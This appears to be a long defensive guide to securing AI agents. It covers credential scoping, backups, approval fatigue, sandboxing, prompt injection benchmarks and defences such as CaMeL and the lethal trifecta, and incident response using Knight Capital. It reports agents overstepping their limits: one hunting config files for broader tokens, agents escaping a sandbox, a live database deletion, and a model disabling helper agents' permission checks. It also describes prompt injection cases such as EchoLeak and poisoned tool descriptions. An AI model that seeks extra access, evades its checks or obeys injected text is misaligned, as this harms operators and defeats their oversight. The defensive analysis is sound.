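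Giving an agent narrow credentials achieves little if it can find broader ones, and coding agents are known to search for alternatives. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching settings and configuration files for other tokens. The operator should run the same search before the agent does, from inside the agent's environment and with its permissions, covering project files, settings, command histories and the agent's own notes.

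Deleting the file is not enough because other copies may exist. Staff need to revoke the credential at the service that accepts it and then confirm that it no longer works. Cline's release process was compromised because this check was skipped. The safest arrangement keeps real credentials out of the agent's environment. A separate program, called a proxy, holds the credential and adds it to each request that passes the rules, so the agent cannot read or leak it.

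### The PocketOS deletion with three changes

Narrower tokens, delayed deletion and separate backups would each have changed the outcome at PocketOS, in different ways.

| Change | What happens to the request | What PocketOS loses |
|---|---|---|
| None | Railway deletes the volume at once | More than 30 hours of normal service |
| Token that works only in staging | Railway refuses, provided the volume belongs to the live system | Nothing |
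| Token that can only change domains | Railway refuses | Nothing |
| 48-hour delay on deletion | Railway schedules the deletion and staff cancel it | At most a short interruption |
| Nightly backup with another supplier | Railway deletes the volume | Up to a day of bookings, plus the time to restore the rest |

Restricting the token to staging might not have prevented the deletion. PocketOS had stored the token to manage domains, probably for the live system, so it would have needed access there. Only a limit on the operations the token allowed would certainly have prevented the deletion.

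The delay would have worked because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, and the window was 48 hours. Railway has since applied the delay to requests from programs as well. But the delay covers only deletion, so if the agent had overwritten every booking with a wrong date, PocketOS would have had nothing to cancel and would have needed an earlier copy of the data.

Backups also have to be kept longer than it takes to notice an error. If an agent saves the wrong number for a supplier's bank account and the supplier complains two months later, a week of nightly backups will contain only the wrong number.

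A backup should not depend on the same credential as the original, and preferably not on the same supplier. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a $124 billion fund that would have lost all the data it kept with Google Cloud if it had not also had a third-party backup. Google's copies in other regions did not prevent the loss. No agent was involved, but an agent with enough authority could cause the same kind of deletion. In May 2026 Google blocked Railway's own account and took Railway offline. Customers who needed a backup stored with Railway during that outage might not have been able to reach it.

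A backup in separate storage can still be deleted along with the original. Railway's recovery feature keeps its archive in a separate storage area. But when a customer with a single database server turns the feature off, the proposed change also deletes the archive unless the customer edits the change first. An agent with permission to approve such changes could delete both the database and the archive. A person or a system the agent cannot reach should therefore hold the backup credential, and staff should practise restoring from the backup. PocketOS's data existed throughout its outage, but the company didn't know that.

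### When to ask a person

Human approval suits actions that are hard to undo, affect many people and happen rarely. If approval requests arrive all day, people stop reading them. The person approving also needs enough information to judge the request.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission requests according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they engage when the question is worth their time.

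A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%). The rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

Claude Code's automatic check, a model that classifies actions as safe or dangerous, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The human testers caught only six that it missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

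Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this result, because it was about to make the automatic check the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and someone guarding a live database might be more careful. The decline within a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had just as much at stake after 50 requests as at the start.

The decline happens because almost every careful reading turns out to have been unnecessary. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes 20 seconds to read carefully, a reviewer has to read for about five and a half hours to catch it. People learn to approve requests without reading them, and many turn the requests off entirely. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

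Automatic checks also make mistakes. Anthropic tested an earlier version of its classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that staff examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

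The refund agent has a backlog of 180 valid refunds. To keep the number of approval requests low, staff could approve the whole list once and separately review any refund above £200. If five refunds exceed that amount, staff make six decisions instead of 180. The harness must then refuse any refund that is not on the approved list, since otherwise the agent could issue refunds that staff had not approved.

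The approval request should come from the service or the harness, which have accurate information about what will happen. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval requests, so that the user saw one action and the system ran another. At PocketOS, a useful request would have shown that the volume held the live database, that deleting it would also delete its backups, and that the newest other copy was three months old. Crane wants such confirmations to require a step the agent cannot complete itself, such as confirming by text message. The action should wait until someone answers.

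### Containers, virtual machines and outbound traffic

Permissions govern the services an agent uses openly. Isolation limits what else code in the agent's environment might touch, and its two common forms are containers and virtual machines.

A container is a group of programs with a restricted view of the computer. It shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host computer and every other container on it. This lets containers start quickly and run in large numbers with little overhead, but a flaw in the kernel could give a program access to the host and the other containers. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. Code that takes over that kernel is still confined to the virtual machine unless it can also exploit a flaw in the software that simulates the hardware. Virtual machines use more memory than containers and usually start more slowly.

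A well-configured container may be enough for an agent that edits documents, but an agent that runs code from strangers or is being tested on cyberattacks needs at least a virtual machine. In either case, controls on network traffic should sit outside the isolated environment, because an agent that takes over its environment can change any rule kept there.

Operators should block outbound traffic by default and permit only a short list of destinations. A list of forbidden destinations can't give the same protection, because operators would have to anticipate every harmful site, including ones that don't exist yet. The list of permitted destinations should also specify which operations are allowed at each one, since an agent that needs to read bug reports may not need to post them.

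An agent can leak data just by reading a web page, because opening the page sends out its address. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) notes that an attacker can trick an agent into opening an address that contains private data. The forum, an industry group of AI developers, describes a safeguard that lets agents automatically open only addresses already in public indexes. This reduces the risk, but the agent may still be able to send data through a permitted service.

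### Everything reachable from one sandbox

An agent may be able to reach other systems through the services it is permitted to use, because each service has connections of its own. At OpenAI, agents got out through a package service they were supposed to use. To find such paths, the operator can draw a map of the system, with a box for each component and an arrow from one box to another if the first can send data to the second, change it or use a credential it accepts. The arrows include connections that nobody intends the agent to use.

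Suppose the online shop has a second agent, which repairs the shop's software from inside a sandbox. Its map might be:

- Sandbox → package store, code repository
- Package store → internet
- Code repository → build server
- Build server → order database, key store
- Key store → payment service

The build server automatically runs any code that arrives in the repository, and the key store holds the shop's credentials. To compute the agent's reach, staff start with the sandbox, add every box its arrows lead to, and repeat from the new boxes until there are no more to add.

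| Round | Newly reachable |
|---|---|
| 1 | Package store, code repository |
| 2 | Internet, build server |
| 3 | Order database, key store |
| 4 | Payment service |
| 5 | Nothing |

The sandbox has only two direct connections, but the agent can reach seven things, including the shop's money. Staff can now look for the arrows whose removal helps most. If the build server runs only code that a person has reviewed, the arrow from the repository no longer works automatically, so the agent can't reach the build server, order database, key store or payment service. Stocking the package store from a source with no internet connection removes the agent's path to the internet. With both changes, the agent can reach two things instead of seven and still do its job.

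The review is a weaker barrier than the disconnected store because the reviewer could approve bad code out of habit. Staff might draw it as a dotted arrow and separately count what can be reached through it. They should also add an arrow for every credential they find in the search. At PocketOS, a credential in a forgotten file connected the staging environment to the whole Railway account, and a network diagram would not have shown that connection.

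The calculation gives the worst case because it assumes the agent can use every connection, though many would require a flaw that may not exist. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that can search for flaws, but a more realistic estimate might help in deciding which connection to fix first.

### What current guidance recommends

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* gives the strictest advice. It says organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, particularly to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also suggests considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all. Under this advice, neither the refund agent nor a coding agent with access to a live database should be in use yet.

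The Frontier Model Forum accepts riskier uses and focuses on containing them. It recommends firm limits on tools and actions, enforced outside the model's reasoning so that text in the agent's input can't override them. It supports human confirmation for irreversible actions but worries that people will click through the requests, creating an "illusion of oversight". It sees promise in granting permissions only when a task needs them and revoking them afterwards, but lists the method as an open research question.

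The forum's members sell agents and the agencies are responsible for national security, so their positions are unsurprising. The agencies' rule is safer for an organisation that cannot work out everything its agent can reach. An organisation that has worked this out, tested its backups and limited the agent's credentials has some basis for going further, at least where it could absorb the worst possible loss.

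Both consider existing security standards relevant. The forum names several from the US standards agency NIST, including its Cybersecurity Framework and digital identity guidelines, and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001. These cover many of the basics, such as access control and backups. But the forum notes that the NIST framework dates from 2014 and wasn't designed for agents, and that common login systems assume software behaves predictably. An organisation could meet such a standard and still leave a powerful access token where an agent can find it.

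NVIDIA (2026) applies the principle of outside enforcement in its Open Agent Safety Platform. The platform's software component, OpenShell, runs each agent in a sandbox and denies access by default. A supervisor outside the agent's process checks outbound requests and can allow a read while blocking a write to the same service. According to NVIDIA, the supervisor also holds the real credentials and supplies them only after a request has passed its checks. Unlike a system prompt, these limits sit outside the agent, so NVIDIA says the agent cannot override them even if an attacker has compromised it. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the platform also includes monitoring in hardware.

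OpenShell also includes a "policy prover", which uses formal logic to check whether a set of permissions stays within the operator's boundary. If it doesn't, the prover produces an example action that would cross the boundary. This check resembles the reach calculation and could be much more thorough, but it covers only the permissions in its model, so it would miss an undiscovered flaw in a permitted service.

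TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that the platform could have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. Whether it would have depends on the rules OpenAI would have written for it. If those rules had allowed access to the package service, even a ban on writing to it might not have stopped the agents from leaving messages there. OpenShell is also new software. Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell* lists version 0.1.7, from November 2026, and notes that until the release just before it, the program that manages the sandboxes could start without authentication.

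### The cost in speed and usefulness

Every limit sometimes blocks legitimate work, and reducing those blocks can let more unwanted actions through. The fast first stage of Anthropic's classifier, used alone, wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. Adding a slower second stage cut the wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Over 2,000 ordinary actions, that means eight interruptions instead of 170. Anthropic chose to use both stages because users who are interrupted 170 times are likely to turn the check off.

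Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because each new ability needs its own configuration and anything that requires network access weakens the isolation. Expiring permissions are awkward for recurring jobs. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an agent that updates a calendar from an inbox every day. If its access expires after each run, a person or a program has to renew it daily, and renewing it automatically is close to giving the agent a permanent credential.

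The benefits of looser control are harder to measure. Anthropic reports that business users of the automatic check complete about 25% more code contributions, but those users chose to adopt it and may have been more productive anyway.

Adding permissions to an agent is easier than discovering which ones it never needed. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends deploying agents incrementally, and a log of refused requests makes this practical. If the shop's software agent repeatedly requests access to a test database that its work plainly requires, staff can add that one connection and recompute the map. If it requests access to the key store, staff should find out why before changing anything.

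## Keeping untrusted content from directing the system

Even a tightly limited agent needs some permissions to do its job, and an attacker can try to misuse them. The office agent in the threat map has to pay invoices, so a thief might hide text in an invoice telling the agent to send them a payment. Operators have four main defences. They can choose a model whose developer trained it to ignore such text, filter what the agent reads and does, fix its plan before it reads anything from outside, or separate the abilities an attacker would need. Training and filters make a successful attack less likely. Fixing the plan or separating abilities can rule out some attacks, but usually prevents more legitimate work.

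### One stream of text

As David C noted, a language model reads instructions and data as one stream. Software splits all of it into tokens, short pieces of a few letters each, and the model computes each new token from everything before it. The harness labels the different parts, but the labels are tokens too, and the model has only learned from examples how much weight to give the text that follows them, so nothing in the computation forces it to treat an invoice, for example, only as data.

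A language model therefore has no equivalent of the separation between commands and data that protects a database. The Frontier Model Forum describes a partial substitute, in which developers transform untrusted text to make its origin obvious to the model. This helps the model identify where the text came from, but the model can still get it wrong.

A rule to ignore all instructions in outside text wouldn't work either, because users often want the agent to follow some of them. Someone who asks a coding agent to install a program expects it to follow the installation guide, which a stranger wrote. The agent therefore has to distinguish the instructions the user would want it to follow from the rest, and an attacker only has to make a malicious instruction look like one the user would want followed.

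In August 2025, Willison (2025) posted the claim that no agent systems were secure against these attacks. Ten months later, OWASP researcher Ariel Fogel still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI (Poireault, 2026). Some models have become much harder to hijack since then, but they still read instructions and untrusted content as one stream.

### Training the model to ignore embedded instructions

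Developers train models to rank instructions by source, an approach called an instruction hierarchy. Typically, the operator's instructions outrank the user's, and text in a document or web page has no authority of its own. To teach this, a developer can give the model practice tasks with instructions planted in the material and reward it for finishing the tasks without obeying the planted instructions.

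The security company Gray Swan built one of the best public tests of the result with AISI, AISI's US counterpart and several model developers. Gray Swan runs open competitions in which people try to hijack agents with hidden instructions. For the test, it removed duplicate entries and selected 1,804 attacks that worked well across several models. They cover 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a computer through its screen. Each attack is designed to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money.

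Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which dates from September, gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within a certain number of tries.

| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 tries, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without filters designed for prompt injection, so their results mostly reflect the models themselves. Fable 5.1 was weakest when operating a computer through its screen, with a rate of 4.1% after 15 tries, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use.

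These figures are biased because Anthropic leaves out any model that the competitors had targeted. Competitors often tailored their attacks to that model, which would make it look worse than the rest. Leaving it out makes the comparison fairer, but every model in the results then faced attacks developed against other models, while a real attacker may prepare for the model the operator uses.

A direct attack comes from the person typing to the model, while an indirect attack arrives in something the model reads. According to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. An operator can't rank this result against Anthropic's, because the two companies' tests differed.

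Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a finding that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A collection of thousands of attacks may repeat the same one many times, so a model trained on it could learn to recognise that attack well but learn little about the rest.

### Filters on what comes in and what goes out

A filter is a separate program, often another model, that looks for signs of an attack. Anthropic's auto mode uses two. The first is a set of prompt injection probes that inspect what a tool returns before the main model acts on it. The second is the automatic check on each proposed action. A hidden instruction therefore has to get past the probes, then the model, then the action check.

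Anthropic tested auto mode on agents that use a web browser, with ten attacks in each of 110 environments. Of the 1,100 attacks on Fable 5.1, 29 (2.64%) succeeded without the filters and none succeeded with them.

The probes were less effective when used alone in a harder test of coding agents. Gray Swan's Shade, an automated attacker that learns from its failures, made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. In the newest version of this test, the probes cut Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. In a third test, of agents that operate a computer through its screen, two of 2,800 attacks succeeded both with and without the probes.

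In the coding test, a separate filter against cyber misuse also made the system easier to hijack. The filter hands suspicious requests from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Opus 4.8, which was more vulnerable to these attacks. It handed over about 64% of the requests in this test, including all those that led to a hijacking. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself did so. Anthropic says it is working on the problem.

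Fable 5.1's perfect record on the remaining requests may overstate its resistance to attacks, because the cyber filter could have removed the most aggressive ones first. Either way, an operator needs to know which model will answer and to test the agent with all its filters switched on.

Like the model it protects, a filter has to tell harmful instructions from legitimate ones. A strict filter blocks ordinary invoices that ask the customer to quote a reference number, while a lenient one lets carefully worded attacks through. The Frontier Model Forum supports using filters to lower attackers' success rates, but advises against relying on detection alone.

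### One try, many tries and attackers who adapt

An attacker who emails an invoice agent can keep sending new versions. Each one is another chance to succeed, because the wording changes and the model's answers vary from run to run. VentureBeat reported February 2026 figures for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on agents that operate a computer through its screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The single-attempt rate alone would therefore greatly understate the risk from a persistent attacker.

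Models have since improved a lot on this kind of task. In the September test with 2,800 attacks, which also allowed 200 tries per scenario, the attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in only two of 14 scenarios.

It also matters whether success is counted per attempt or per scenario. The share of attempts that succeed measures how often a single malicious email will work, while the share of scenarios with at least one success measures how often a persistent attacker will eventually get in. The two figures differed widely in the coding test. The results below are for models that reasoned before acting.

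| Coding test, 200 tries in each of 40 scenarios | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.68% | 0.3% |
| Attempts that succeeded, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 90.93% | 19.47% |
| Attempts that succeeded, stronger attacker, with probes | 12.80% | 18.21% | 15.76% |
| Scenarios with at least one success, stronger attacker, with probes | 36 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

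With the probes on, about seven in eight attempts against Fable 5.1 failed, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 90% of the scenarios.

The table also shows how much a result depends on the attacker. Opus 5 resisted more than 97% of attempts by the earlier version of Shade but fewer than 10% of those by the stronger one, although the scenarios and the number of tries were the same. Gray Swan trained the earlier version against older Claude models, and trained the stronger one for longer and on more varied attacks. The ranking also changed, with Opus 5 looking safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker and less safe against the stronger one.

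Fixed test sets have an extreme form of this weakness because their attacks never change in response to a failure. Developers can also train their models and filters on well-known attacks, which raises the score without necessarily helping against new ones. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% success rate for attackers after 15 tries against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's September figure for the same model was 4.8%. By then the results included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and Anthropic had also started sending some requests to an older model.

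The contrast was even greater for Claude Code's auto mode. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm. The firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each and reported that none succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. The two results are compatible because the 720 failed attempts are good evidence about those 72 attacks and others like them, and Rehberger's attack was of a different kind.

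Anthropic argues that the Shade tests are harsher than real life because the attacker practises on the same scenarios it will face, whereas most criminals don't know how their target has set up its agent and are more likely to be detected if they try repeatedly. This argument is fair for a private agent in a small firm but much weaker for public software projects, where attackers can read the agent's settings, as some on GitHub evidently did, and practise on a copy.

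*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, also reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. It uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor benefits from this result because it sells security services, but the result agrees with the other adaptive tests. No operator should assume that a model or a filter will stop a determined attacker.

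A buyer given a single percentage by a supplier should therefore ask how many tries the attacker had, whether the attacker could adapt, and whether the test used the model and filters the buyer will get.

### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

An ordinary agent decides each step after reading the results of the last one, so hidden text in those results can change its course. Some designs prevent this by settling the steps in advance. The best known is CaMeL, which, according to the Frontier Model Forum, converts the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter then runs the program, tracks where every value came from and enforces the operator's rules.

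If the user asks the office agent to pay an invoice, the program might have four steps:

1. Extract the supplier's name, the order number and the amount from the invoice.
2. Look up the supplier's bank account in the firm's records.
3. Compare the amount with the order.
4. If they match, pay that amount into that account.

The model writes these steps from the user's request alone, before anything has opened the invoice. Designs of this kind usually have a second model, with no tools, read the document. At worst, hidden text can make the second model return a wrong name, number or amount. The text can't add a fifth step that forwards the firm's emails to a stranger.

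The interpreter also records where each value came from. The amount came from the invoice, and the bank account came from the firm's records. A rule can then allow payments only to accounts from the records. If a thief's account number reached the payment step, the interpreter would refuse the payment because the number came from an invoice.

The case for this defence rests on how the software works, not on a success rate from a test. Ordinary code applies the rule, so repeated attempts and clever wording don't change the result. This holds only if the interpreter has no defects and somebody has written the right rules. If no rule covers the amount, an attacker who changes £400 to £4,000 will succeed without changing the plan.

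The larger drawback is reduced flexibility. If a user asks an agent to "read the complaints and do whatever is needed", the agent can't plan its actions until it has read them. The program can include branches for expected situations, such as a refund or a replacement, and send everything else to staff. This works well for invoices, which mostly look alike, but badly for web research or repairing unfamiliar software, where each step depends on what the agent has just found.

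### Keeping three abilities apart

To steal private data through a hidden instruction, an attacker needs an agent that reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can communicate with the outside. Security practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. Meta's "Rule of Two" allows an agent at most two of the three in one session unless a person supervises it. Meta's version treats changes to outside systems, such as payments, the same way as communication.

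Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, had all three abilities. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in it called EchoLeak, which meant that a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user doing anything. A patch has since closed this one route, but an assistant that never combined the three abilities would not have had it.

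The Frontier Model Forum suggests three ways to apply the idea to an email agent. The agent could process messages only from trusted senders, see only part of the inbox, or write only to approved recipients. Each restriction makes the agent less useful, and the forum leaves the operator to decide whether the protection is worth it.

As with CaMeL, the case for the rule rests on its logic. The rule prevents a particular kind of theft whatever the attacker writes, provided the operator classifies every ability correctly, which is harder than it sounds. An attacker can hack a trusted sender's account, and an agent that is only allowed to read web pages can still send data out by putting it in the address of a page it requests. The firm also has to count the office agent's access to its bank account as sensitive, as well as its access to private data, because a thief who wants £5,000 doesn't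 need to read anything confidential.

An agent that follows the rule and has only two of the abilities can still do harm. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can post on public websites might have no private data to leak, but an attacker could still use it to spread malicious text to other agents. A limit that applies only within a single session also does not prevent an agent from saving a poisoned note in one session and acting on it in the next.

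### Checks on tools, memory and settings

The defences against prompt injection assume that the agent's own parts are as the operator approved them. Three kinds of check protect that assumption.

For tools, operators can use signing and pinning. A supplier signs a release with a secret key, and the harness verifies the signature before installing the release. Like a security certificate, the signature proves only where the software came from. Pinning fixes the approved version by storing a digital fingerprint of the tool's code and description. The harness does not load the tool if either has changed.

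An add-on's description matters as much as its code. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts an April 2025 demonstration in which researchers at Invariant Labs built an add-on that supposedly offered a random fact each day. Its description changed after installation, and the new text misled the agent into sending the user's WhatsApp history to a stranger through the genuine WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved. Pinning the description to the installed version would have caught the change.

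A pinned tool doesn't receive security fixes until somebody approves the new version, which adds a little work to each update. The delay can also protect a firm. The altered version of Cline was available for only about eight hours, so a firm that waited a day before installing updates would have avoided it. For new tools, the Frontier Model Forum describes directories of vetted software, with anything from elsewhere run in a sandbox before it can access real data.

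Each note in the system's memory should include its source, the date and the session that created it. The harness should write these details, because a hijacked model could falsify them. The operator can then treat notes differently according to where they came from. For example, a supplier's email may provide a delivery date, but it can't authorise a new bank account. The record also makes cleaning up much faster, because staff can find and delete every note that came from a sender who turns out to be malicious.

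Laboratory results suggest that memory defences are needed. MINJA, the technique for planting memories through ordinary queries, got its false entries into memory 98.2% of the time, according to Chu. But no benchmark in Chu's survey tests attacks that persist from one session to the next, so operators have no standard test for comparing memory defences.

SmarterArticles reports that attackers have begun planting malicious configuration files that agents load and trust in every session. An agent may also weaken its own settings. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, it found very rare cases in which the model launched helper agents with their permission checks disabled. The model did this to finish the user's task, with no attacker involved. Agents should therefore be able to read their settings but not change them. A second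 person should approve each change, and a program outside the agent should regularly compare the live settings with the approved copy.

### One invoice, followed through the defences

Suppose an attacker sends the small firm an invoice that looks like one from its regular supplier, for the usual £4,000. The file contains hidden instructions for the agent to pay a different account and save that account in its notes for future payments. The amount is below the £5,000 limit, so the existing permissions allow the payment.

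| Defence | What happens to the hidden instruction | What legitimate work suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | The model usually ignores it | The model may also ignore a supplier's genuine request |
| Probes on incoming text | They usually flag the invoice and hold it for staff | Some genuine invoices wait for no good reason |
| Fixed plan with tracked values | The payment can go only to the account in the firm's records | Invoices that need an unusual step go to staff |
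| Separated abilities | The agent that reads the invoice can't pay it, so a person must approve the payment | No invoice gets paid without a person |
| Record of origin in memory | The harness refuses to save bank details that came from an email | A supplier's real change of bank takes longer |

The model or the probes will probably stop this invoice. If both fail, the fixed plan still prevents payment to the thief, whatever the hidden text contains. Pinning the PDF add-on does not help here because the attacker changed only the invoice.

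The fixed plan relies on the memory check. If the firm's records include the agent's own notes, and a hidden instruction has changed the account in those notes, next month's payment will follow the plan and still go to the thief. The plan should take bank details only from a list that the agent can't edit.

The plan's check of the invoice against an order also matters, because without it the firm could still pay the real supplier £4,000 for goods it never ordered. The attacker would gain nothing, but the money would be a nuisance to recover.

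To estimate the staff time needed, suppose the firm receives 100 invoices a month, and 88 of them match a known supplier, an open order and an account on the list. The agent can pay those without approval. The other 12 come from new suppliers or involve changed orders or bank details. At ten minutes each, they take staff two hours a month. Under the strictest reading of the Rule of Two, a person would also have to approve the 88 matching payments, perhaps as one weekly list.

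Some of the 12 will be both urgent and legitimate. When the regular supplier does change banks, its email will look much like the attacker's, and the agent should treat it the same way. An employee then has to phone the supplier on a number the firm already had, and the supplier may be paid a few days late.

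## Detecting, stopping and recovering from runaway behaviour

Some runaway behaviour will get past every limit and filter, and the damage then depends on how long it lasts. On 1 August 2012, an automated trading system at Knight Capital, a US brokerage, ran out of control for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The system contained no AI, but Knight's staff, like people who oversee AI agents today, had to notice that fast software had gone wrong, decide to stop it, and then stop it. In its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, explains why this took so long.

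### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July, staff installed new software on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function originally counted the shares it traded so that it would stop once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not retest the function.

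When the market opened, incoming orders activated the old function on the eighth server. The function could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in more than 397 million shares. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

Staff had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before trading began, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading opened, senior staff saw a large volume of trades building up in a holding account. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it and the monitoring screen didn't display it. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly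 tell where the new trades were coming from.

Knight's staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, and that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

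Enforcing the account's $2 million limit would have made the loss far smaller. Knight built up unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning. At the average pace, the positions would have passed the limit in about a second. The final loss was about 7% of the positions, so stopping at the limit might have cost roughly $140,000, plus the cost of any orders already on their way to the exchanges.

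### The three parts of time to stop

The delay has three parts:

**Time to stop = detection + decision + execution**

The detection stage lasts from the first out-of-bounds action until a person or program identifies the problem. The decision stage follows and lasts until someone orders a stop or a rule triggers one. The execution stage then lasts until the system can no longer act.

| Part | An incident in which it failed | What shortens it |
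|---|---|---|
| Detection | AISI's agents acted against outsiders for up to three days before an alert | Monitoring that follows each run live, and alerts that reach someone on duty |
| Decision | Knight's staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading | A written rule for when to stop, and authority for the person on duty to apply it |
| Execution | A Meta researcher's messages failed to stop her email agent | A tested switch outside the model, within reach of the people who need it |

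Operators should time detection, decision and execution separately in a drill, because speeding up a stage that is already short saves little. The runaway refund agent loses £240 a minute, so a ten-minute stop costs £2,400. If detection takes seven of those minutes, decision two and execution one, an instant off switch would save only £240, while detecting the problem in one minute would save £1,440.

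### What to watch

A circuit breaker is an automatic rule outside the model that halts the system when it crosses a limit on spending, rate or type of action. It reduces the decision time to almost nothing, since nobody has to decide. For the refund agent, with its 180 valid refunds averaging £40 each, the shop might set these limits:

| Signal | Normal behaviour | The breaker trips if |
|---|---|---|
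| Rate | Up to 30 refunds a minute | The agent issues more than 40 in a minute |
| Spending | About £7,200 for the whole backlog | The total passes £8,000 |
| New destinations | Each refund goes to the card that paid | A refund goes anywhere else |
| Use of credentials | Reading orders and issuing refunds | The agent edits an order record |
| Departure from the task | One refund for each returned order | An order gets a second refund |

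Each of the agent's three ways of running away trips a different breaker. If a fault makes it repeat refunds, the last rule stops it at the first repeat. If it marks orders as returned to clear the backlog, the credential rule stops it. If an outsider redirects the money, the destination rule stops it. The rate limit might miss all three, because six bad refunds a minute is well below the agent's normal pace. The spending limit would catch any of them eventually, but up to £8,000 might already have gone.

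The SEC points out that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. This very simple check would have exposed the router's departure from its task almost at once, even if nobody knew about the old function. An operator can check an agent in the same way, by comparing the work it receives with the actions it takes.

A breaker works only if it can block the next action. Knight's monitoring screen showed trades after they had happened, and it fell behind when volumes were high. The firm had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router. Its position limits did not count orders that it had sent but not yet completed. The refund agent's breaker should therefore sit between the agent and the payment service, and count pending refunds as well as completed ones. Only a person should be able to reset it, since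 an agent that could reset it might treat a tripped breaker as an obstacle to work around.

Rate and spending limits do little against slow harm. AISI's agents went out of bounds far too rarely to trigger a rate limit. A rule about new destinations would have had a better chance of catching them. A tripwire might have too, such as a decoy password that no legitimate task requires, because even a single use of it is suspicious. OpenAI is adding tripwires to its research systems, along with automated probes that regularly test whether its controls still work.

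Other departures from the task are harder to express as a rule. An operator usually needs another model to catch them by reading the agent's actions and, where available, its written reasoning. OpenAI's monitors check for behaviour such as deception, destructive actions and attempts to get around safeguards. A monitor of this kind can catch behaviour that no rule covers, but it also raises false alarms.

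### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions, and one in 10,000 runs away. Its monitor detects 95% of the runaway sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the ordinary ones.

- Of the 100 runaway sessions, the monitor flags 95.
- Of the 999,900 ordinary sessions, it flags about 1,000.

The share of alarms that are real is therefore:

**95 ÷ (95 + 1,000) ≈ 9%**

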